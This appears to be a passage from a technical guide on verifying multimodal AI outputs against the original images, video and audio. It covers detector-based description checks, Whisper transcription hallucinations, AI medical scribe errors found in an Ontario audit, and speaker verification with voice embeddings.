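VBackChecker, which Guo and colleagues propose, tests a whole description at once. This avoids the danger of splitting it into claims that are each true, but of different people. The method receives the picture and a phrase such as "the worker in a yellow vest beside the forklift". If it finds a match, it produces a marker and outlines the matching pixels. If it doesn't, it produces a different marker and a written reason, for example that the tree is on the left of the picture, not the right.

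Earlier models of this type could outline things but seldom rejected a detailed description. When the picture showed a person in black next to a white wall, one accepted "person in white". To train VBackChecker, Guo and colleagues had a model describe objects in 30,000 images and then alter the descriptions, for instance by changing a colour or adding an object. This gave 300,000 true examples, a third of them with outlines, and 500,000 false ones. The training also gave extra weight to the choice between the two markers. Without training on drawing outlines, the accuracy of the verdicts fell from 62.5% to 57.3%.

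The researchers tested the method on 3,000 descriptions written by 18 models and labelled by people, about half of them false.

| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBackChecker | 64.1% | 39.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 31.4% | 6.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o, with an explanation | 53.8% | 18.4% | 68.3% |

Guo and colleagues describe their method, VBackChecker, as rivalling GPT-4o. Its accuracy is lower than GPT-4o's, but it catches more of the false descriptions. The difference in errors caught is greatest for relations, such as "beside the forklift", where VBackChecker caught 64.9% and GPT-4o at best 39.2%. VBackChecker has 7 billion parameters, which makes it small enough for a company to run on its own computers.

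In a set of 1,000 descriptions of which 100 are false, VBackChecker would catch 64 of the false ones and wrongly flag about 352 of the 900 true ones, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. Its accuracy also depended on which model had written the description, ranging from 73.7% for Fuyu-8B to 46.2% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, with GPT-4o at 54.1%. At these rates, it could help choose which claims to send to a stronger check, but it shouldn't block an action by itself.

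### Comparing a claim with an altered version

An outline or a box is good evidence only if the verifier would have responded differently to a false claim. To test this, a June 2026 method for medical images first uses a language model to extract from the text each finding that should be visible. A verifier trained on medical images searches the image for that finding, and then for an altered version that the image should not support.

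Suppose a report mentions fluid at the base of the left lung, and the altered version mentions a tumour there. If the verifier marks the fluid with high confidence and finds little sign of the tumour, the image supports the report. If it marks the same region with similar confidence both times, it is probably responding to something unusual there, whatever the text calls it. The method therefore calculates an uncertainty score from the confidence for the original finding, the confidence for the altered one, and the overlap between the two regions.

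The same comparison could test the colour of a vest. The layer would search for "a worker in a yellow vest" and then "a worker in a blue vest". If both searches return the same person with nearly the same score, the detector is matching the worker regardless of colour, so its box is not evidence for or against claim 2. The comparison only works if the altered description is false. If somebody in a blue vest is also in the frame, both searches should succeed, and the layer has to check where each box is.

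### Reading a number again

A misread digit from a label or document can do more damage than a wrong colour, and the error can't be detected from the sentence alone. If the plate on the forklift in the clip gives a maximum load of 1,500 kg and the generator reports 1,800 kg, a detector can confirm that there is a plate, but the number needs a second reading.

To check a reported number, the layer needs its position in the image, either from the generator or from a text detector. The layer crops that region from the original image at full resolution and passes it to a text reader that isn't given the reported value. It then compares the new reading with the reported value digit by digit, ignoring differences that don't change the value, such as the comma in "1,500". If the image is too blurred to distinguish a 5 from an 8, the layer should return "cannot tell".

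The number must also belong to the right label. On a delivery note with a line for each belt, a generator might copy "40 boxes" correctly from the line for belt ten but report it for belt two. A crop of the number alone would not reveal the error, so the crop, or a second one, should include the row label, the column heading and the unit. If the document includes a total, the layer can add up the lines and compare the result with it, which will often expose a misread digit without another look at the image.

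A second reading can still be wrong. In Su and colleagues' test, the best model correctly answered 62.7% of the questions about text in images. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, reading such text was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. For a load limit or a dose, it makes sense to also compare the reading with a record of the permitted values and send any disagreement to a person.

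### Events in video

A single frame can show that a load is raised, but not whether it is going up or down. To check an event, the layer has to turn it into states it can confirm in individual frames. Yang and colleagues' system similarly rewrites video claims as questions about particular frames.

For example, a model might claim that "the worker steps back before the forklift moves". The layer can find the worker and the forklift in every frame and record their positions. A program then finds the first frame where each one moves. If the worker first moves in frame 40 and the forklift in frame 46 of a 25-frame-per-second clip, the worker moved 0.24 seconds earlier. A generator that received one frame per second could not reliably determine that order, but the original clip shows it.

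For states that boxes can't capture, such as whether the driver is looking at the worker, the layer can send the model the same question about each frame separately. Each request should leave out the model's earlier replies, because a mistake about the first frame could influence the rest. The program also has to track each person from frame to frame. Otherwise it might mistake one worker leaving the picture and another entering it for a single person who has moved.

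The more frames a detector checks, the more likely it is to make at least one error. If it wrongly finds a person in 1% of frames, and the errors are independent, a ten-second clip with 250 frames has a 92% chance of containing at least one false detection. Requiring the detector to find the person in several consecutive frames can reduce these errors, but a shadow can mislead it in all of those frames. Requiring more frames also makes it more likely to miss somebody who appears only briefly.

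### Where region checks fail

Small objects are difficult because detectors also shrink the image. The version of OWL-ViT that SSAV uses takes images 768 pixels across and divides them into squares 32 pixels wide. A vest 60 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame shrinks to 24 pixels, narrower than one square. The layer can cut the frame into overlapping tiles and search each one, but every extra search adds another chance of a false match.

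Hidden objects cause similar trouble. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers in their test, and 16% involved something partly covered or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring. Each question was counted once for every model that failed it. Warehouses have many such scenes, with people behind shelves and pallets in front of wheels, so a low detector score there is poor evidence that an object is absent. This matters most for claims that a verifier confirms by finding nothing, such as "nobody else is near the forklift".

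Repeated objects weaken SSAV in particular, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the picture contains two forklifts, and two of the four phrases lead to one and two to the other. Persistence drops to 0.50, and dominance drops to about 0.50 because the runner-up is a real forklift with nearly the same score. With the same semantic score and overlap as in the first case above, the final score is 0.32 instead of 0.46, so the second forklift lowers the method's confidence that the picture contains a forklift. Ren and colleagues suggest comparing several boxes from each search in future versions.

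SSAV finds the objects in a caption with a fixed list of category names and synonyms, so it never checks objects that aren't on the list. A warehouse would need its own list, with entries such as "pallet jack" and "reach truck". Even then, the four searches for each object differ only in the words around its name. If the detector can't recognize a reach truck, all four are likely to fail or to pick out the same ordinary forklift. Adding synonyms and a plain description would make the searches more varied, but Ren and colleagues haven't yet tested how well the method handles synonyms.

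Replacing the detector with a stronger general model helps only up to a point, because visual perception is the main weakness of those models too. Perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. On the test's deliberately hard vision questions, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered all four versions of a question correctly on all four attempts in 90.2% of cases, compared with 69.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

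In 40% of the failures, including 173 of the 303 counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such an answer looks plausible, but a rule about people near a forklift may depend entirely on whether there is one person or two. Asking again helps with some of these errors. Across the 18 models, about half of the lost reliability came from questions that a model sometimes got right, and the other half came from questions that it failed on all six attempts.

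On the questions that Kelly and colleagues considered for their test, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (76%). The models showed the opposite order, with 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Still, the order suggests that doubtful claims about what is in a picture are good ones to pass to a person. People typically took about a minute to answer a vision question in that test.

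## Checking transcripts and described sounds against the recording

The fifth claim in the warehouse report, that somebody says "stop belt two", can be false in two ways. The generator may have misheard Ana saying something similar, such as "stop belt ten". *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) gives "this guy" for "the sky" as an example of this error. The generator may instead have invented words that resemble nothing in the recording, for example by transcribing the squeal of a conveyor as an order when nobody spoke.

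The layer has to catch both errors, but they need different checks. Checking whether the audio contains speech catches an order invented from conveyor noise, but not a wrong belt number. Studies of speech recognisers usually use "hallucination" only for inventions, and this section does the same when reporting their results.

### From "Careless Whisper" to newer tests

Most of the research concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips through it in spring 2023, taken from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. In about 1% of the clips (187), Whisper added phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers classed 38% of these additions as harmful because they described violence, included made-up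 names or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a newsreader. Additions were more likely in clips with longer stretches without a voice, so they affected people with aphasia more often.

Koenecke and colleagues found invented text by transcribing each clip twice and comparing the results. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts had these words nearly right, but one also included a mixing bowl and the other an egg wash. Running a recogniser again is an easy first test, but it misses invented text that is the same each time.

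In 2025, Barański and colleagues ran a later version of Whisper, large-v3, on 301,317 clips of noise, silence and everyday sounds without speech. It produced text for 40.3% of them, and a quarter of those texts were "thank you". The figure is much higher than Koenecke and colleagues' 1% because none of these clips contained speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports a more specific invention, in which a car horn was transcribed as "the train is coming up". In a recording from a loading bay, that could easily pass for a real warning.

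### Is there any speech?

A voice activity detector is a small model that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. If the detector finds no speech where the order should be, the layer can treat the quotation as unsupported or, for a stop order, send it to a person.

Barański and colleagues tested this by adding noise before or after the words in speech clips. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number actually spoken. It can exceed 100% when a recogniser adds many words, and Whisper alone had a rate of 104.8%. Removing the parts without speech before transcription lowered the rate to 8.0% with a detector called Silero, but only to 68.3% with an older one called WebRTC, so the choice of detector matters.

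Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found a similar benefit on three collections of non-speech sounds. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 47% of the clips on average, and adding an external speech detector cut this to 5.2%. The detector didn't reject any of the real speech in their test, but that speech came from audiobooks, where it is easier to detect than a shout over a forklift engine.

Their own method, which adjusts Whisper's internal signals, rejects more real speech at stricter settings. One setting reduced the rate to 4.1% and rejected 1.4% to 2.9% of the real speech. A stronger setting reduced the rate to 0.85% but rejected more than 10% of the real speech. In the warehouse, a rejected clip might contain a real order to stop a belt. The researchers suggest keeping uncertain stretches and either transcribing them again or having a person review them.

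Whisper's built-in speech test is unreliable. It discards a segment only if the model gives a high probability that there is no speech and also has low confidence in the words. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out that invented text often has high confidence and a low no-speech probability, so it passes the filter.

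A separate detector has limits too. A radio playing in the background counts as speech, and the detector doesn't test which words somebody said.

### Does the text fit the sound?

The next check compares the length of the text with the duration of the speech. English at 150 words a minute comes to about 15 characters a second, including spaces. "Stop belt two" has 13 characters, so it fits into a second of speech, but a 60-character sentence does not. The layer should count only the time that the speech detector marked as speech. Otherwise, a long invented sentence could pass the check because it is spread over half a minute of machine noise.

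Forced alignment tests the words themselves. It takes the text as given and finds where each word would fit best in the recording:

1. An acoustic model divides the recording into short slices, typically 20 milliseconds long, and estimates the probability of each letter or speech sound in every slice.
2. A program considers the ways of laying the text along the slices without changing its order, and chooses the one with the highest total probability.
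3. Each word receives a start time, an end time and a score.

A common way to score a word is the geometric mean:

word score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of slices assigned to the word, and each p is the probability of the expected sound in one slice. A low score suggests that the word isn't in the recording. Barański and colleagues propose alignment as a second test for suspected inventions, and they treat implausibly long or short speech sounds as another warning sign.

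The alignment program has to place every word of the transcript somewhere in the recording, even if nobody said it, so an alignment doesn't show that the transcript is correct. It is more useful to align a competing text to the same stretch and compare the scores, as in this invented example.

| Text | "stop" | "belt" | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop belt two" | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| "stop belt ten" | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

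The sound fits "ten" much better, so the layer should not pass the order for belt two. The warehouse has a fixed number of belts, so a program can score every belt number against the recording. If two numbers score about the same, the layer should abstain.

The scores need to stay separate for each word. If nineteen words in a twenty-word sentence score 0.85 and one invented word scores 0.15, the average only drops to 0.815. A little background noise could lower it by the same amount.

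### Does a second recogniser agree?

A second recogniser can transcribe the same stretch of the original recording. It should not receive the first transcript, because a model given both text and sound may follow the text. A program then compares the two transcripts, after converting "2" and "two" to the same form. The program should focus on words that an action depends on, such as the belt number, and not on words like "please". If the transcripts disagree on the belt number, that is a reason to hold off on the action.

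*Sommelier* (2026), a system that prepares speech for training other models, runs three recognisers and accepts a word if at least two agree. If all three differ, it uses Whisper's output. That makes sense when the aim is to fill every gap in a large dataset, but a verification layer should return "cannot tell" rather than accept a word that only one recogniser produced.

Agreement between recognisers is weaker evidence than it seems, because different recognisers invent many of the same things. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) listed the words and phrases that seven recognisers invented when transcribing company earnings calls. Thirteen appeared on all seven lists, including "okay", "yeah", "thank you" and "ahead". If a driver asks whether belt two can start again and nobody answers, two recognisers could both write "yeah", and the belt could be restarted because they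 agree.

The choice of second recogniser therefore matters. Whisper large-v2, large-v3 and large-v3 Turbo had very similar lists, while Nvidia's Parakeet had the list that differed most from the others. Parakeet seems better to pair with Whisper than another version of Whisper, although it also hallucinated all thirteen shared phrases. Even two unrelated recognisers can both transcribe an unclear "ten" as "two".

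### Does the text match a known invention?

Speech recognisers invent the same phrases so often that a list of them is useful. In the *HALAS* recordings, the ten most common phrases made up 55% of a recogniser's inventions on average. But a list that contains "thank you" will also flag the phrase when someone really says it. Barański and colleagues (2025) therefore kept only phrases that appeared more than four times in clips without speech and are rare in ordinary English. This removed "thank you" from their list but kept "thanks for watching".

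Removing the listed phrases and any loops, in which a recogniser keeps repeating the same words, lowered the word error rate on the noisy clips from 104.8% to 17.1%, or to 6.5% when the Silero detector was also used. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's own list helped much less. It reduced the share of non-speech clips with invented text only from 44.3% to 38.8% in one collection and from 76.1% to 75.4% in another.

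Differences between the tests explain much of the gap. Loops accounted for about 70% of the errors detected in the first study, so removing them helped a lot. The second study counted a clip as a failure if any text remained, and its list came from only 1,200 clips. A phrase list is easy to add to a speech detector, but it can't replace one. A match should lead to another check of the audio, since somebody may have said those words.

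### The checks on real speech

All of these checks appear to work better on noise than on speech. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, June 2026) tested several of them on the *HALAS* recordings. The data contain 3,611 outputs of Whisper large-v3. Two annotators compared each output with the sound, and a third settled disagreements. They found words with no phonetic correspondence to the recording in 858 outputs, or 23.8%.

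The researchers chose clips on which the seven recognisers disagreed most, and the annotators left out clips with no speech or with several people talking at once. The test therefore measures how often Whisper invents words within difficult speech, which a speech detector can't catch. It doesn't measure how often Whisper invents words in everyday use.

Single checks did poorly. Among those that need no correct transcript, characters per second did best, with an AUC of 68.2%. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is as English, reached 66.0%, and forced alignment reached 60.8%. Matching a list of known phrases reached 53.8%, and looking for repeated phrases reached 50.3%, both close to chance. Alignment may have scored low because the study judged whole outputs, where averaging can hide one bad word. A layer that aligns only the words "belt two" might do better, but the study didn't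 test this.

Combining signals helped, though mostly when the detector also had a correct transcript written by a person.

| Detector | Needs a correct transcript | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own confidence signals | No | 23.6% |
| Language model, reading text only | No | 32.8% |
| Several text features combined | No | 37.7% |
| Language model, reading text only | Yes | 58.7% |
| Several text features combined | Yes | 62.8% |
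| Probe of Whisper's internal states | No | 65.5% |

A live system has no correct transcript to compare against, so only the rows marked "No" apply to it. Flagging every output would have given a higher F1 than Whisper's own confidence signals did. The combined text features, which include alignment and characters per second, reached only 37.7%.

The probe is a small network that uses Whisper's internal values as Whisper writes each word. In the paper's cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data, the probe had an F1 of 65.5% and an AUC of 87.6%. In the final comparison on separate test recordings, it had an F1 of 62.1% and an AUC of 85.0%.

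On those test recordings, it caught 67% of the outputs with inventions, and 58% of its flags were correct. These figures and its accuracy imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the outputs without inventions. If it did equally well on ordinary recordings where only 1% of outputs contain an invention, about one flag in fourteen would be correct.

### Why short invented words escape

The researchers compared the errors of the probe with those of the text features and the language model, both of which used a correct transcript. All three detectors missed the same 12% of the inventions, almost all of them single words such as "was" or "the". The language model caught 40% of the one-word inventions, the probe 59% and the text features 67%.

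A short invented word is hard to detect. It fits the grammar, so the text reads normally, and it is too short to noticeably change the number of characters per second. Forced alignment can match it to a small part of a neighbouring sound. A second recogniser may add the same word, because the invented words that recognisers most often share are short. Even next to a correct transcript, an extra "was" looks like an ordinary mishearing.

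Most of these words are harmless, but a few could change an action. If the transcript has "yeah" after a request to restart a belt, the layer should test that word separately, with a speech detector and an alignment limited to the moment of the reply. A person can also listen to that second of sound. For a restart, the plant could require a full phrase such as "restart belt two", which gives the checks more sound to analyze.

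### A probe does not listen again

A probe uses the internal states of the same recogniser that produced the transcript. If noise caused an earlier stage of the recogniser to represent "ten" as "two", the probe has no access to the lost detail. It can show that Whisper's states resemble those that produced invented text before, but it doesn't check the sound independently. It also requires access to the recogniser's internal states and must be trained for each recogniser.

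Detectors of this kind can fail on unfamiliar recordings as well. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) trained detectors on how strongly two speech models attended to the sound and to their own earlier words. The detectors beat simpler measures of uncertainty on recordings of parliamentary speeches like those in the training data. On noisy phone calls, one detector flagged 76% of outputs from the model Qwen-2-Audio, although only 21% counted as hallucinations, and the simpler measures did better.

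Warehouse audio is more like the phone calls than like recordings of a parliament. If a builder uses a probe at all, they should first test it on sound from the site, then use it to choose which stretches get a fresh check against the recording.

### Sounds other than speech

A generator may also describe sounds, for example by adding "a reversing alarm sounds" to the warehouse report. These sounds contain no words to align, so the layer needs a sound event detector, a model that scores a recording for each sound on a fixed list.

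In *REVE*, Song, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these on descriptions by the same Qwen model. Human labels for the recordings supported only 16% of the sounds mentioned in the descriptions. The best separate detector, CED-Base, removed 93.8% of the unsupported mentions but kept only 75.8% of the supported ones. It took about 10 milliseconds to process a ten-second clip, so speed doesn't limit its use.

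For 1,000 mentions, the results would be:

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the labels | 156 | 118 |
| Not supported | 844 | 52 |

Three in ten of the remaining mentions are still unsupported, and the check deleted 38 correct mentions. The human labels leave out some sounds in the recordings, so a few of the mentions counted as false may be true. The researchers set the threshold to keep at least 75% of the supported mentions. For an alarm, a plant would probably want to keep far more of them, even if that meant accepting more false ones.

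Overlapping sounds make the task harder. Song and colleagues tested their own method, REVE, which uses numbers that the generator has already computed from the sound, on artificial mixtures whose contents they knew exactly. Its AUC was 99.6% with one sound, 96.4% with two and 93.2% with three. CED-Base had an AUC of 90.1% over all the mixtures. The mixtures had only eight kinds of sound and no background noise, while a warehouse has engines, belts and voices all the time.

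Asking several audio models doesn't solve the problem if they all have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues found that their three-model panel's errors came mainly from overlapping sources and ambiguous sounds. The researchers also note that their audio models were much smaller than their image models, so some of the gap between sound and pictures may close as better audio models appear. Using a stronger language model as the final judge already helps, as replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2 raised macro F1 by 6.6 points on audio descriptions and 4.5 on image descriptions.

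Asking the generator which part of the recording it used is not enough to check its description. Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *From Attention to Semantics* that an audio model attended to the recording about as strongly when it invented a sound as when it described a real one. In one case, the model described a bleating goat in a clip of running water and people talking. The researchers silenced the ten stretches it had attended to most while mentioning the goat, then ran it again. The new description left out the goat, but it also left out the water, which was real.

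The layer can still use such a stretch to choose where to look, provided a separate detector then examines the original sound there. Separate microphone channels also help. If one microphone hangs near the loading bay and another near belt two, a reversing alarm should be louder in the first. Finding nothing in a noisy recording proves little, as with hidden objects in a picture, so the layer should usually abstain on claims such as "no alarm was on".

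### Medical notes

Doctors already rely on AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the medical note. Errors may arise when the system transcribes the conversation or when it summarises the transcript, so a checking layer should compare the output of both steps with the recording.

In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) described how the province had tested scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. Each supplier received the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes. Among the 20 approved products:

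- 9 fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found", which nobody had discussed;
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed;
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and 6 did so in both.

All 20 made at least one of these errors and still won approval. Accuracy counted for 4% of the score, less than a seventh of the weight given to having a presence in Ontario. It had no minimum score, so a product could get zero for accuracy and still pass. The suppliers also produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

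Two recordings are too few to estimate how often a product makes mistakes. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), Toronto consultant Will Falk replies that the tests date from 2024 and that better systems have appeared since. He adds that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes.

The first point is fair, and the audit can't show how today's products perform. The second depends on what doctors do in practice. Ontario told doctors in its guidelines to review the notes, but the products did not have to make them confirm that they had. Supply Ontario, the agency that ran the selection, has agreed to look into requiring this confirmation. It also agreed to set minimum scores but rejected the advice to give accuracy and security more weight.

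*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), published in JMIR Medical Informatics, describes a California pilot in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The doctors reviewed 356 of its 7,545 draft notes and found no significant errors in 94.7% of them. The other 19 notes contained an error that the doctors thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Hallucinations appeared in 11.5% of the notes and omissions in 18%, including minor errors.

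If the assessed notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a potentially serious error. The true number could well be higher, because the doctors judged their own consultations from memory, typically about four hours later, without comparing the notes with a recording. A doctor who has forgotten a remark about weight loss won't notice that it is missing. Doctors also left unchanged 15% of the 960 notes for which the supplier had editing data. Some of these may have needed no changes, but the data don't show whether anybody read them carefully.

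A check against the recording would support the doctor's review. For a prescription, the layer can find the moment when the doctor names the drug, align that name and similar-sounding names to the audio, and have a second recogniser transcribe the passage. If the results differ, the doctor can replay those few seconds before signing. For "no masses found", the layer should look for a passage that supports the statement and mark the statement as unsupported if there isn't one. Finding missing details requires the reverse check described earlier, which starts from the recording.

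### When the recording is gone

These checks are impossible once the recording is deleted. Reviewers can't identify the recogniser's mistakes from the transcript alone. Saved scores and timestamps show that a check took place, but nobody can repeat it with a better recogniser or listen to the recording to settle a dispute.

Clinics still have good reasons to delete recordings. The Ontario audit lists recordings of conversations between patients and health professionals among the personal information that a privacy assessment should cover. A recording contains more than is needed for the note, such as remarks about relatives or the voice of someone who came with the patient. Keeping more recordings also increases the amount of information that a breach could expose.

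The auditor describes a breach in September 2024 in which an unapproved transcription tool recorded a hospital meeting where staff discussed patients, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Deleting the audio would not have prevented this, so clinics also have to control access to transcripts.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the recording until the checks have run and the doctor has reviewed the flagged passages and signed the note. The clinic could then delete everything except passages still in dispute. It should set a time limit so that it doesn't keep a recording indefinitely when a note goes unsigned, and tell patients how long it keeps their recordings.

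The same approach suits the warehouse, where microphones also pick up private conversations. The plant might keep the seconds of audio around each stop or restart order until its safety staff have reviewed the event, and delete the rest at the end of the shift. The excerpt should begin early enough to include any question before the order, since a reply like "yeah" is hard to interpret without it.

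## Checking who spoke against the voice in the recording

The warehouse program cuts the power to belt two because the report names Ana, a shift supervisor, as the speaker. The layer therefore has to check both that the words "stop belt two" are in the recording and that the voice is Ana's.

The layer can check whether two passages have the same speaker by comparing those parts of the clip with each other. To check whether that speaker is Ana, it needs evidence from outside the clip, such as an earlier sample of her voice, a badge reading or a record that she signed out the radio the order came from.

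Many transcription services distinguish voices without identifying the people speaking. They use diarization, which divides a recording by who spoke when and gives the voices labels such as "speaker 1". The labels often start afresh with each recording. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, added a voice-matching step to five commercial services and tested whether each person kept one identity. On two dinner-party recordings, processed in five-minute pieces, ElevenLabs had the lowest error rate (44%) when labels only had to be right within each piece. Its error rate rose to 74% when labels had to stay consistent throughout. The rate for the researchers' own system rose only from 54% to 55%. Even when a label stays consistent, someone still has to link it to a person to name the speaker.

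### From a passage to a score

The check on Ana's voice uses speaker embeddings. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a voice sample, so that samples of the same voice lie close together whatever the words are. The steps are:

1. Find the start and end of each word in the order by forced alignment.
2. Cut that passage from the original recording, leaving out the replies before and after it.
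3. Remove any stretch in which a second person is talking.
4. Measure how much clear speech remains.
5. Compute an embedding from the passage, and another from the known sample with the same network.
6. Compare the two embeddings by cosine similarity.
7. Accept the name, reject it or abstain.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

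Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and the order's was (2, 2, 1), Ana's sample's was (2, 1, 2) and that of a second worker, Marek, was (2, −1, 2). By the formula above, each has a length of 3. The order scores 8/9, or 0.89, against Ana and 4/9, or 0.44, against Marek. Real embeddings have more numbers, such as 192 in the widely used ECAPA-TDNN model.

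The next table shows four invented versions of the clip. The layer accepts Ana's name if her score is at least 0.60 and at least 0.20 higher than Marek's, and rejects it if her score is below 0.30. It abstains in all other cases, and on any passage with less than 1.5 seconds of clear speech.

| Passage | Clear speech | Score for Ana | Score for Marek | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can someone look at that pallet? Stop belt two." | 3.5 s | 0.72 | 0.21 | Accept "Ana" |
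| The same words in another voice | 3.5 s | 0.18 | 0.69 | Reject "Ana" |
| The same words in a third voice | 3.5 s | 0.22 | 0.19 | Reject "Ana"; speaker unknown |
| "Stop belt two" alone | 0.9 s | 0.47 | 0.39 | Abstain |

The speaker in the third row could be the visiting driver, who has no stored sample, but a program that just chose the best match would name Ana. The last row is the order as quoted in the report, and it is too short to identify the speaker.

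The right thresholds depend on the network, the microphones and the room. Vispute and colleagues' system accepts a match at 0.5 but adds the new passage to a person's stored samples only at 0.7 or more. The stricter threshold makes sense because a wrong addition would affect every later comparison.

### Short turns, overlap and changed voices

Researchers usually report the equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where a system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts other people. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSpeaker*, measured how it rises as clips get shorter. Their own model had these rates:

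| Recordings | Full length | 2 s | 1 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (VoxCeleb1-O) | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| English, speakers of the same sex and nationality (VoxCeleb1-H) | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Chinese (CN-Celeb) | 7.6% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

A short clip contains few speech sounds, so its embedding depends more on the words spoken and less on the voice. Training on long clips makes this worse. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), a standard system had an equal error rate of 18.4% on one-second clips. Retraining it on short clips lowered the rate to 10.3%, and the paper's method lowered it to 8.3%.

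Distance and noise reduce accuracy at least as much. *DAME* (Jung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five-second voice samples with one-second test clips. The equal error rate of ECAPA-TDNN was 4.8% on an English celebrity test, but 18.5% on speech from distant microphones in noisy, echoing rooms. The paper's best improved system still had a rate of 15.5% in those rooms. A warehouse is more like the second test. With that system, and a threshold that makes the two error rates equal, the layer would reject about one in six of Ana's one-second orders and accept about one in six from other people.

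A longer phrase, such as "This is Ana on the day shift, stop belt two", would also help because it gives the voice check about three times as much sound. Saying the name doesn't prove who is speaking, since anyone can say it.

Overlapping speech is harmful because one embedding then mixes two voices. Vispute and colleagues tested this on 20 meetings. When they kept overlapping speech out of the voice evidence, 41% of the words were wrong, missing, added or credited to the wrong person, compared with 68% when they included it. Both conditions used the overlapping sound for the transcript. Separating the overlapping voices first lowered the figure to 33%. A layer can only remove overlap that has been marked, and four of the five commercial services marked almost none, so a builder who uses one of those four needs a separate overlap detector.

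People also change their voices. Gołębiowska and Syga (2026), in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing*, used laboratory recordings of 36 people. The best existing model had an equal error rate of 0.12% when both clips were in a normal voice, and 6.77% when one was whispered. Additional training for whispers reduced this to 5.27%. With added noise, the existing model's error on normal and whispered pairs rose to 27.5%. The study didn't test shouting, but a shout over a forklift engine also differs from a sample recorded in a quiet office. It would be sensible to record Ana's sample on the warehouse floor through the same microphones, and to include a few shouted orders.

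### Plausible but wrong

A language model that receives only the transcript, without the audio, has to infer who spoke from the words. It can infer from "How are you?" and "I am good" that two people are talking, and from "stop belt two" that a supervisor is probably speaking. If the driver shouts that order because he sees a sleeve caught in the belt, the model is likely to attribute it to Ana, the supervisor, and the transcript will still look correct.

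Models that receive the sound can make the same mistake. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HEAR Who Said What*, tested 20 of them on recordings of meetings, conversations and broadcasts. In one task, the model saw one remark and had to pick another by the same speaker from five options. The researchers then made a second version of each recording in which a clone of another speaker's voice said one of the sentences, which changed the correct answer but not the words.

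Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models and a predecessor of Gemini 4, chose correctly in 96.2% of the original recordings but got both versions right in only 47.6% of cases. Independent judgments with 96.2% accuracy on each version would have got about 93% of the pairs right. GPT-4o-audio, an older OpenAI model, fell from 80.0% on the originals to 15.7% on both versions. So a model may score well on ordinary recordings largely by inferring who was likely to say something.

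Training can reduce the problem. Lee and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-Omni, on recordings with swapped voices and rewarded it for writing a transcript with correct speaker labels before answering. Its score on pairs rose from 8.6% to 70.8%, but about three in ten pairs still contained an error, so it is still useful to compare embeddings separately.

### Giving the language model evidence from the voice

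The transcript can still help where the voice evidence is weak, as long as it doesn't override strong voice evidence. *SEAL* (Kumar, Paturi and colleagues, January 2025) gives a language model the diarizer's confidence in the speaker of each word. A score of up to 0.5 becomes "low", up to 0.8 "medium" and anything higher "high". The model then corrects the speaker labels, but it can output only labels, so it can't alter the words.

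Kumar and colleagues tested this on three sets of telephone conversations. The figures below are the extra word errors caused by wrong speaker labels, in percentage points.

| | Fisher | CALLHOME | RT03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diarizer alone | 3.72 | 5.41 | 3.87 |
| Language model with text only | 2.71 | 5.71 | 4.66 |
| SEAL, with a confidence label for each word | 2.12 | 4.68 | 2.34 |

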